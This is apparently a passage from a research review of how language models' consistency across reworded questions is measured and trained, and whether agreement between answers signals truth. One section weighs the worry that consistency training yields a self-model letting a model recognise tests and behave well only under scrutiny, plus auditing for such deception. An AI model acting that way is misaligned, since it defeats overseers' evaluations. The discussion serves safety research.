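Researchers differ considerably in how they define consistency. Novikova and colleagues found that some invent definitions to suit their own study, others use very broad ones, and some give none. One widely used scheme has several logical types. A model shows negational consistency if it gives opposite verdicts on opposite statements, and symmetric consistency if swapping two inputs makes no difference. It shows transitive consistency if, when it accepts that A implies B and B implies C, it also accepts that A implies C. Other researchers write about moral, factual or informational consistency. Some of the apparent neglect may come from this varied vocabulary, because a search for "consistency" misses work on robustness, prompt sensitivity and sycophancy.

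The work of testing consistency grows quickly with the number of wordings. A test with 1,000 questions in ten wordings needs 10,000 answers, and comparing every pair of answers to the same question takes another 45,000 judgments. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a study of five models on 120 tasks that used 3.24 million combinations of prompts and examples, or 5,400 per model and task. Wu and colleagues used a small model to judge answers because they had tens of millions of pairs to compare. They tested ten of their 26 models on only one benchmark because these models often needed a lot of time and computing power.

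Cost doesn't explain why a developer would skip consistency tests altogether. Asking 400 questions in two wordings takes only 800 answers. If 20% of the answer pairs disagree, that figure will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

The difficulty of keeping paraphrases equivalent has also changed how researchers work. Faghih and colleagues used two checks, a model judge and an entailment test, to catch paraphrases that had drifted in meaning. Wu and colleagues cite this drift as a weakness of paraphrase tests. Their method adds a neutral sentence and leaves the question itself unchanged, but the added sentence could also make the two versions unequal by hinting at the answer, so they had to check for such hints.

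### Objections to the goal itself

Novikova and colleagues mention that less consistent models may produce more creative work and adapt better to different users. These benefits don't conflict with consistency as long as developers choose the relation between questions carefully, as the earlier examples of café names and allergies show. Novikova and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent answers may encourage users to think critically and check what they read, but this can happen only if users see the conflicting answers, and most people ask a question once.

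Training for consistency could still make a model too rigid. Suppose two users ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and one adds that she takes a blood thinner. She should get a different answer, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. If the developer's program treats her remark as an irrelevant personal detail, training will reward the model for ignoring it. At an error rate of 5%, a set of 100,000 training pairs would contain 5,000 with this kind of mistake. In a test, the same errors would only make the score less accurate.

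Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency constraints may reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility, and they say that how to balance robustness against harmful rigidity is an open empirical question. They also argue that a model which could reliably explain its behaviour would be valuable in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate. Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on what people can do with the explanations. A hospital might accept slightly more errors if the explanations help its staff recognise and correct them, but a patient using the same model alone at home would get worse advice with no one to correct it.

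Human ratings of consistency would also be a problem, because people can mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one and rate it highly. Pres and colleagues therefore advise developers to use human feedback sparingly and not to treat it as the gold standard. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training could amplify sycophancy in models built for their experiment.

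The most far-reaching objection is that demanding consistency might lead a model to develop a model of itself. Developers might demand consistency across many situations, over long periods, and between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. A model could meet each demand separately, but it may be simpler to represent what it is, how it tends to behave and how people treat it. With such a self-model, it could recognise that it is being tested in a particular conversation. This could support planning over longer periods, including a strategy of behaving well only under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues attribute the concern about self-models to Bengio and colleagues (2025).

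How much this matters depends on the kind of consistency that developers train. To give the same answer to two wordings of a question about MSG, a model has to represent the question's meaning but needs no information about itself. Training a model to predict which requests it will refuse, by contrast, directly rewards knowledge of its own behaviour. Pres and colleagues note that behavioural consistency doesn't strictly require a self-model, though one becomes more useful as the demands grow stronger and more general. Their argument doesn't establish how strong the demands would have to be, and finding out would take an experiment.

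They reply that consistent models which describe themselves reliably should be easier to oversee. A model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and they cite one case, recorded by Betley and colleagues (2025), of a model reporting its own misalignment. Auditors could also compare a model's explanations with its actions. The more situations they compared, the harder it would be for a model to keep up a deception.

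Part of this reply holds even for a dishonest model. Testing one wording tells an auditor more about a model's general behaviour if its answers stay consistent across wordings. But a model can also give the same false account of itself under every wording. To expose it, an auditor has to compare the account with what the model does elsewhere, including in situations that the model takes for ordinary use, because a model that recognises tests may match its account only during them. Pres and colleagues accept that tests for deception and for a model's awareness of its situation remain essential for any model trained in this way.

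## Training a model to answer equivalent questions alike

A model that answers "yes" to every question, or always declines to answer, scores as perfectly consistent when questions are reworded, but it is useless. A developer who trains for consistency has to prevent the model from learning these degenerate solutions.

### Penalising the distance between two answers

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, can answer equivalent questions differently. For one chest X-ray, the model before fine-tuning gave "yes" a probability of about 99.98% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but only 35% when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs, so the answers should match.

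Their first attempt penalised only the distance between the model's answers. Let p be its probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the original wording, and p′ its probabilities under the paraphrase. The training tries to minimise

consistency loss = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so the formula averages both orders so that neither wording serves as the reference. The loss is zero only when the probabilities are identical. Within the first pass through the training data, the model was answering "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

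Including negated questions would penalise this solution. But a model that gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each would still satisfy the rule without using the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan instead added a term for accuracy:

loss = consistency loss + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)]

Here y is the correct answer, and they set λ to 1. The table shows the loss for three invented models on a test where half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no".

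| Model | Consistency term | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% "yes" to everything | 0 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 90% on the correct answer under one wording, 60% under the other | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 90% on the correct answer under both wordings | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model that always says "yes" has the lowest possible consistency loss but by far the highest total.

The researchers trained on 500 pairs of questions and tested on 158 other questions. The share of questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. With so few test questions, a 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about −10 to +6 points if we treat the two runs as independent, so the results don't rule out a substantial loss.

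The accuracy term pushes both wordings towards the same correct answer, so it should reduce flips even without the consistency term. The main comparison is between the trained and untrained models, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two terms. In preliminary runs, giving the accuracy term more weight made the gain in consistency smaller, which suggests that the consistency term contributed to that gain.

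This method needs paraphrases and an answer key but no judge, because a program can compare two probabilities directly. With free text, the program can't compare every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. A developer can instead give the model the same fixed answer after each wording of the question and compare its next-token probabilities at each position. This lets the developer compute the penalty, but it tests agreement only along that one answer.

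### One target answer for many wordings

Another method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects several wordings of each question and gives them all the same target answer. The targets differ between questions, so a model that always says "yes" scores badly. The developer needs a paraphraser and a source of targets, which can be an answer key or a stronger model. The method works with text of any length, but it favours one exact wording. If the target is "16 November 2025", training also penalises "Nov. 16, 2025".

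Choi used a variant for the multiple-choice questions in RoParQ. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase of it. The model has to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase, and check that the paraphrase leads to the same option before answering. The table shows the results for three small models. Spread is the average variation in accuracy between the three wordings of a question, and lower is better. It is converted from Choi's logarithmic score into percentage points.

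| Model and subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
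| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six cases. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

Llama's gains in consistency are the largest but also the least reliable, because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would alter its answers to those questions, and some of the inconsistencies would disappear by chance. Choi also compares the trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't show whether the paraphrase check itself helped. Testing that would require training another model on the same questions without the check.

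*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did include such a comparison. Chain of Guidance produces the training data and extends the researchers' earlier Ask-to-Choose prompt. GPT-4 rewords a question in four ways, answers each version and shortens the answers to a word or two. For each wording, it then picks the best answer from a list that also contains the correct one from the answer key. The researchers used the resulting question-answer pairs to fine-tune two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

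Training all of Llama 3's weights on Chain of Guidance data built from TruthfulQA questions raised entailment between its answers to paraphrases from 21.6% to 53.1%. The same kind of training without Chain of Guidance raised it to 50.1%, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, and the Chain of Guidance data added three points. For Llama 2, entailment rose from 21.8% to 42.1% with Chain of Guidance and to 38.8% without it.

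The source of the training data also affected the results. The team repeated the experiment with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Data from GPT-4 raised Llama 3's entailment score to 27.0%, while data that Llama 3 produced by the same procedure raised it only to 22.5%. The smaller models seem to have benefited mainly from imitating a stronger one.

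People graded Llama 2's answers before and after LoRA training. Training with Chain of Guidance raised accuracy from 49.9% to 53.1%, compared with 52.3% for training without it. The share of answer pairs in which both answers were correct rose from 32.6% to 34.7% with Chain of Guidance but was 32.5% without it. These gains are small, and the test had only about 80 questions with their paraphrases.

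Fine-tuning significantly lowered scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The drop was larger when Raj and colleagues trained all the weights, and larger still with more training questions. They describe the model that combined these two choices as "unusable in a number of other tasks" and recommend LoRA, which improves consistency much less.

### The model's own answer as the target

A developer without an answer key can take the target from the model itself. Chua and colleagues introduced such a method in 2024, called bias-augmented consistency training, to reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out the steps. The model first answers a neutral prompt x₀, such as "Is MSG safe to eat?" The developer keeps this answer y and adds a biasing remark to the prompt, such as "I'm sure MSG is harmful." Training then minimises

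loss = −Σ log p(y | x), summed over all versions x except x₀

The target comes from the model before training and stays fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by drifting towards the same answer to every question. The method works with free text and needs a way to produce the biased prompts, but no judge.

But the model also copies its own mistakes. Suppose it is right on 80% of neutral prompts and 60% of biased ones. Copying its neutral-prompt answers perfectly would raise its accuracy on biased prompts to 80% at most. If the biasing remarks are sometimes right, copying also teaches the model to ignore good information. Ma and colleagues found this side effect in training against sycophancy.

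*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) compared this output-based method with one that works on activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Activation consistency training pushes the activations for the biased prompt towards those for the neutral one, so it doesn't need a target text. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but the output-based method was more effective against attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The activation method had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests, which matters because refusing everything is one of the degenerate solutions.

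They see a practical advantage in generating the targets from the model about to be trained. A fixed set of example answers goes out of date as models improve, but a developer can automatically produce new targets for each model.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) later compared both methods on five models. On a sycophancy test where 50% means no sycophancy, the average rate fell from 90% to 78% with the output-based method and to 80% with the activation-based one, so most of the sycophancy remained.

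### Rewarding answers that agree

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score a model's answers, not a target text. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, scores each answer by how well it agrees with the model's answers to other wordings of the same question. The researchers call the resulting system Con-RAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents related to a question, and the model answers with those documents in its prompt.

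In training, the model writes four answers to each of six wordings of a question. The reward for an answer is its average similarity to the answers given to the other wordings. Training then reinforces the answers whose reward is above the average for their own wording. In a smaller example, the model gives two answers to each of three wordings of a question about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. Similarity is 1 for the same date and 0 for a different one. The model gives these dates.

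| Wording | Answers | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1937, 1937 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| B | 1937, 1932 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| C | 1932, 1937 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Training makes "1937" more likely under wordings B and C. Under A, both answers have the same reward, so nothing changes. The bridge did open in 1937, but if most of the answers had been "1932", the same calculation would have made that wrong answer more likely.

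The method needs a paraphraser and a fast measure of similarity. Comparing each of the 24 answers with the 20 answers to other wordings takes 480 comparisons per question. The researchers reduced this to 72 by comparing each answer with three others chosen at random. They also measured similarity by counting shared words or word pairs, although such counts can miss a decisive "not". Replacing word counts with BERTScore in a test gave about the same consistency (60.1% compared with 59.3%) and accuracy (60% compared with 59%), as judged by a model, but the graphics processors drew 37% more power.

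For questions with short answers, the researchers rewarded the model for matching the answer key as well as for agreement. For questions that need longer answers, they rewarded only agreement and added a small penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, to keep the answers from becoming vague or trivial. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B. A judge model decided whether answers to different wordings were consistent. Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the correct answer for the first four sets, and the share that the judge considered correct for the last two.

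| Questions | Answer key in the reward | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | yes | 77.8% | 91.3% | 74% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | yes | 62.5% | 73.6% | 42% | 48% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | yes | 65.5% | 77.8% | 37% | 40% |
| MuSiQue | yes | 48.2% | 72.3% | 12% | 25% |
| ELI5 | no | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | no | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

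Consistency rose on all six sets, and accuracy rose on five. The gains in accuracy look larger under a stricter measure that requires the answer to match the key exactly. On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. But 74% of the model's answers already contained the right answer before training, so much of that rise came from dropping surplus words.

The benefit also depends on the search program, because different wordings often retrieve different documents. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 41.5% to 55.2% when the wordings retrieved mostly different documents, but only from 64.9% to 67.5% when they retrieved mostly the same ones, so the model partly learned to cope with different evidence. When the researchers gave every wording the same documents, consistency still rose from 68.2% to 75.5%. This result better indicates how the method might affect a model without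 a search program.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen-2.5 3B on TriviaQA separates the two rewards.

| Reward | Consistency | Answer contains the correct one | Answer matches exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy only | 75.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% |

Combining the two rewards did better than using either alone on every measure, which is the best evidence among these studies that a consistency term can add something to training on correct answers. The researchers cite the rise in exact matches from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that rewarding agreement alone improves accuracy. But accuracy rose by only one point on the more lenient measure, so the model may mostly have learned a more uniform format.

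Rewarding agreement alone didn't make this model collapse, whereas the distance penalty did make MedGemma collapse. The type of question may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and a model rarely answers "yes" when someone asks for a name or a date, but it can always give that degenerate answer to a yes/no question.

The training did use an answer key for the short-answer questions. The researchers gave the correct answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases, because otherwise the meaning drifted. One paraphrase turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the answer and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. A developer without an answer key may therefore reward a model for giving the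 same answer to different questions.

### Paraphrases without a consistency term

When the right answer is known, training on many wordings may make an explicit consistency term unnecessary. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* using OpenVLA, a robotics model based on Llama 2. OpenVLA receives a camera image and an instruction and produces the robot's next movement as a series of tokens. Its developers had fine-tuned it for ten simulated tasks with only one instruction for each.

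OpenVLA completed 85.6% of 250 trials with the original instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases. Li and colleagues then trained it further on the same demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 different phrasings. As a control, they trained another copy on the original instructions for the same length of time. They trained a third version on both the original and a paraphrase of each instruction, with a symmetric KL penalty on the difference between its probabilities for the two. Sadanandan and Behzadan used the same penalty, but here it is applied to the seven tokens that make up a movement.

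| Further training | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Phrasings withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Originals and paraphrases, with KL penalty | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Plain training on paraphrases removed the drop in score. Before the training, the model scored 38.0 points lower on paraphrases than on the original instructions (95% interval for the difference −44.8 to −31.2). Afterward, it scored 2.0 points higher on paraphrases (−4.0 to +8.0). The control, which had the extra training without the new phrasings, still scored 32.0 points lower on paraphrases, so the improvement came from the new phrasings.

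The KL penalty had no measurable benefit. Compared with plain training on paraphrases, it changed the success rate by +2.8 points on the original instructions (−2.8 to +8.4), −2.0 on paraphrases (−7.2 to +3.2) and −2.4 on the withheld phrasings (−8.0 to +3.2). A small benefit is still possible, but these intervals make a gain of more than about three points on reworded instructions unlikely. For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty on an even mix of original and paraphrased instructions. It succeeded on 78.4% of paraphrases, 3.2 points less than the version with the penalty, but this difference is well within the uncertainty of such comparisons.

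A robot that ignores its instruction is perfectly consistent across paraphrases, and it could still succeed in some simulated scenes because the scene alone shows which task to do. To check for this, the researchers gave the models the instruction for a different task. The success rate on the original task was 2.4% before training on paraphrases and 2.8% after, so the trained model was still using the instruction.

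This result applies only partly to question answering. The demonstrations supply the correct movement for every training example, like a complete answer key. OpenVLA had also seen only one instruction per task in its earlier fine-tuning, while a chatbot has seen many ways of asking most common questions. The paraphrases therefore had more to fix than usual, and they left almost nothing for the penalty to improve. Movements are short and have a fixed form, so the study can't show how a penalty would work with free text.

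For factual questions with known answers, the result is a good reason to try plain training on paraphrases first. It doesn't conflict with the Con-RAG experiment, where rewarding accuracy alone left much more room for improvement. Neither study shows what a developer should do when no one knows the right answer.

### The results side by side

The table lists one or two results for each method. The measures of consistency differ, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable between rows. It omits the sycophancy experiments because they measure how far answers move towards a user's hint instead of agreement between paraphrases.

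| Method and model | Supervision besides paraphrases | Change in consistency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan: KL penalty and accuracy term, MedGemma-4B | answer key | flipped answers 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| Choi: fine-tuning with a paraphrase check, Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | answer key | spread 26.4 → 20.1 points | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Raj and colleagues: Chain of Guidance with LoRA, Llama 2 7B | answer key and GPT-4 | entailment 21.8% → 26.5% | 49.9% → 53.1% |
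| Con-RAG, Llama-3.1 8B, TriviaQA | answer key and similarity measure | agreement 77.8% → 91.3% | 74% → 83% |
| Con-RAG, Llama-3.1 8B, Natural Questions | similarity measure | agreement 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |
| Li and colleagues: paraphrased instructions, OpenVLA | correct movements | loss under paraphrase 38.0 points → none | 85.6% → 81.6% |
| Li and colleagues: the same with KL penalty, OpenVLA | correct movements | loss under paraphrase 38.0 → 2.8 points | 85.6% → 84.4% |

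Consistency improved in every row, while accuracy rose in two and fell in five. Most of the falls are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest exception is Llama's 5.3-point drop in mathematics. All the models have at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of late 2026 are likely to have. Larger models also start out more consistent.

### New wordings, follow-ups and long answers

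In the robot study, the benefit of training on paraphrases carried over to kinds of variation that were absent from the training. On instructions with polite phrases and filler words, the untrained model lost 28.0 points, while the trained model had no measurable loss (+2.0, interval −3.2 to +7.6). On instructions with typing errors and irregular capitals, the trained model still lost 6.8 points (−13.2 to −0.4), down from 28.8 before training.

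Training with Chain of Guidance carried over less well. Raj and colleagues wrote deliberately difficult versions of the TruthfulQA questions and tested Llama 3 on them. Entailment between its answers was 37.5% before training, 37.1% after LoRA training on the smaller dataset, and 36.7% after training on the larger, more varied one. On ordinary paraphrases from other collections of questions, models trained with LoRA got slightly better or slightly worse, while models with all their weights trained improved markedly.

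The benefit can also be smaller on new data. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested their model on a Spanish collection of X-rays, which came from different patients and equipment. Flipped answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, a smaller reduction than on the original collection, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* measured how training against sycophancy affected kinds of bias that the training had left out. With the untrained model's bias set to 1, the output-based method reduced bias only to 0.78, while the activation-based method reduced it to 0.04. The two methods had looked almost equally effective on the other sycophancy test, so a single test is not enough to choose between them.

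The biasing hint in these experiments is in the prompt, so they provide only indirect evidence about a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", which comes after the model has answered. The paraphrase experiments described here stop at the first answer, so they don't test whether training on neutral rewordings makes a model less likely to change its answer when a user objects.

Results for long answers vary with the method. After training only on Natural Questions, Con-RAG improved consistency on ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, from 62.8% to 69.5%, while accuracy stayed at 74%. When trained on ELI5 instead, it improved consistency on Natural Questions from 53.2% to 56.8%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%.

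Fine-tuning on reference answers did much worse in the same study. On ELI5 it reduced consistency from 62.8% to 40.8% and accuracy from 74% to 51%. An adapted version of Chain of Guidance reduced consistency to 45.7% and accuracy to 55.3%. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on reworded instructions, then trains it to rank its own responses. That method reduced consistency to 49.0% and accuracy to 58.1%. The Con-RAG researchers ran these rival methods themselves, in a setting the methods weren't designed for. In Raj and colleagues' own test on ELI5, Chain of Guidance raised entailment, but only from 8.4% to 14.0%.

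These losses may occur because a single reference text is a poor target when a question has many good answers. Rewarding agreement avoids this problem because the model can settle on any answer it gives under several wordings of the question. But the long answers in Con-RAG's training were at most 64 tokens, about 50 words, so the results may not hold for answers of several paragraphs.

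## Whether agreement can stand in for truth

Rewarding agreement strengthens whichever answer a model gives most often, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. This would do little harm if the most common answer were nearly always right. Developers could then use agreement to find errors or train a model, even on questions nobody has answered yet. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the model makes.

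### Disagreement as a warning

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect errors. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If the entropy of several sampled answers exceeds a cut-off, a program flags the question, and the system can look up the answer or decline to give one.

A model that has learned when the Golden Gate Bridge opened will answer 1937 nearly every time. One that hasn't may spread its probability over many plausible years, so its answers will differ and have high entropy.

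Researchers rate such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that vary from sample to sample.

### Errors that repeat

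A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Tan and colleagues collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent only if all 16 answers entailed each other. They then tested several detectors on self-consistent and inconsistent errors. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the four models and two sets of questions.

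| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus a probe of another model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The low figure for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples have the same meaning, their entropy is zero, so a wrong answer can't have higher entropy than any right one. Suppose 90% of right answers also have zero entropy. A repeated error then ties with those 90% and looks safer than the other 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to be low. Even the probe, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, was worse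 at recognising repeated errors.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to the largest current systems.

The number of errors counted as repeated depends on how the answers are sampled. *HACK* (2025) found more low-entropy errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3 8B repeated about 12% of its false answers identically in all ten runs. The paper proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is unsure, so that its errors can be detected.

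Training a model to give the same answer under every wording of a question can make its errors harder to detect, because variation between its answers no longer signals a possible error. Training on correct answers lessens this problem because it also removes errors, but training on agreement alone can make an error that appeared under only some wordings appear under all of them.

### Errors that no rewording corrects

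Testing a question in only one wording can miss knowledge that another wording would bring out. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using up to 30 paraphrases of each with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. The wrong answers in a confabulation may differ from one version to the next.

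Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed 35.6% of semantic illusions and 34.2% of confabulations when researchers told the model only to answer. When the researchers also allowed it to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, because the model now expressed doubt about most of those questions. The detectors missed 50.4% of the few confabulations that remained, though the miss rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

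The detectors gave their highest suspicion scores to replies in which the model had already expressed doubt. A detector can therefore look effective partly because it flags answers that readers would distrust anyway. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting these doubtful replies separately from confident errors.

Even when a model answered a question correctly under some wordings, those wordings were usually a small minority. For the median question with semantic illusions, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the wordings and Llama under 13%. Some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses. Taking the most common answer across wordings would recover the right one only if the wrong answers varied so much that none of them came up more often.

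### Why more votes may not help

*Odds Law* (2026) sets out what limits majority voting. For a question with two possible answers, let p be the chance that one sample is right. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of votes grows. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more reliably wrong. With unlimited votes,

share of questions the majority gets wrong = share of questions with p < ½

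Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 70 questions and 20% of the time on another 30. One sample per question gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A majority vote over five samples raises it to about 68%, but no number of votes can raise it above 70%, because voting makes the model's wrong answer more stable on the other 30 questions.

Correlated errors also reduce the value of each additional vote. If γ is the correlation between two votes, then n votes are worth only about

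n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Samples from a single model can be much more alike than that. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models judged such things as whether evidence supported a claim or a mathematical solution was correct. The estimated correlation between repeated samples from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

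*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models that check the steps of mathematical solutions. GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with majority voting. The paper's explanation is that voting reinforces a wrong rule that the model applies consistently, but this can't account for the whole fall if the measure is ordinary accuracy. A wrong majority requires at least half of the votes to be wrong, so voting can at most double the error rate, here from 23.7% to 47.4%. In that case, the voting runs must also have differed from the single run in some other way.

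Combining different models helps if they make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, which is why a probe of another model improved detection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not be the only reason, because the vote also gave the weakest models as much influence as the best one.

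The 9.6% and the 87% differ partly because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, and another gets 20 of the same questions wrong. If 17 of those 20 wrong answers match the first model's, the overlap is 17% of the first model's errors but 85% of the questions both got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted in the first way and also required the other model to repeat its error in every sample. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so some wrong answers will match by chance.

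### The nearest consistent model

Agreement might still improve a model even if it can't identify individual errors. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a result of this kind. They replace a model with the nearest one that gives equivalent questions the same probabilities. If an ideal model would also treat those questions alike, the replacement can't be further from the ideal than the original was. In symbols,

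D(ideal, new) ≤ D(ideal, old) − D(new, old)

Here D is a Bregman divergence, a distance-like measure such as squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term is how far the model had to move to become consistent, so greater inconsistency means a larger guaranteed improvement.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 under one wording of a question and 0.1 under another, and users send both wordings equally often. The closest consistent model, measured by squared error, gives "yes" the average probability, 0.35, under both wordings. The table shows the total squared error, and the number of right answers if the model answers "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 0.5.

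| Model | Squared error if "yes" is true | Right answers if "yes" is true | Squared error if "no" is true | Right answers if "no" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Consistent: 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.845 | 0 | 0.245 | 2 |

If "yes" is true, the total squared error falls from 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97 to 2 × 0.65² = 0.845, but the number of right answers falls from one to none. The theorem concerns the distance between probabilities, and accuracy can fall even when that distance shrinks.

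The squared error falls by 0.125 whichever answer is true, which is also the squared distance the model moved, 2 × 0.25². Averaging brings the model closer to every consistent ideal, including one that is always wrong, so the improvement doesn't show which answer is correct. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 under both wordings is already consistent, so averaging leaves it unchanged even if "yes" is true.

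The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The ideal model treats the paired questions alike.
- The developer chooses from a convex set of models that contains the ideal. Convex means that if two models are available, so is any model that averages their probabilities.
- The developer finds the exact nearest model, giving each question a weight that matches how often users ask it.

A paraphrase that changes the meaning violates the first assumption. If the right answer is "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second, the original model's squared error is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17, and averaging raises it to 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Mohri and colleagues also cover ideals that are not quite consistent. For squared error, their condition guarantees an improvement if the ideal's distance from the nearest consistent model is less than a quarter of the distance the original model has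 to move. Here the ideal's distance is 0.5 and the original model has to move 0.125, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

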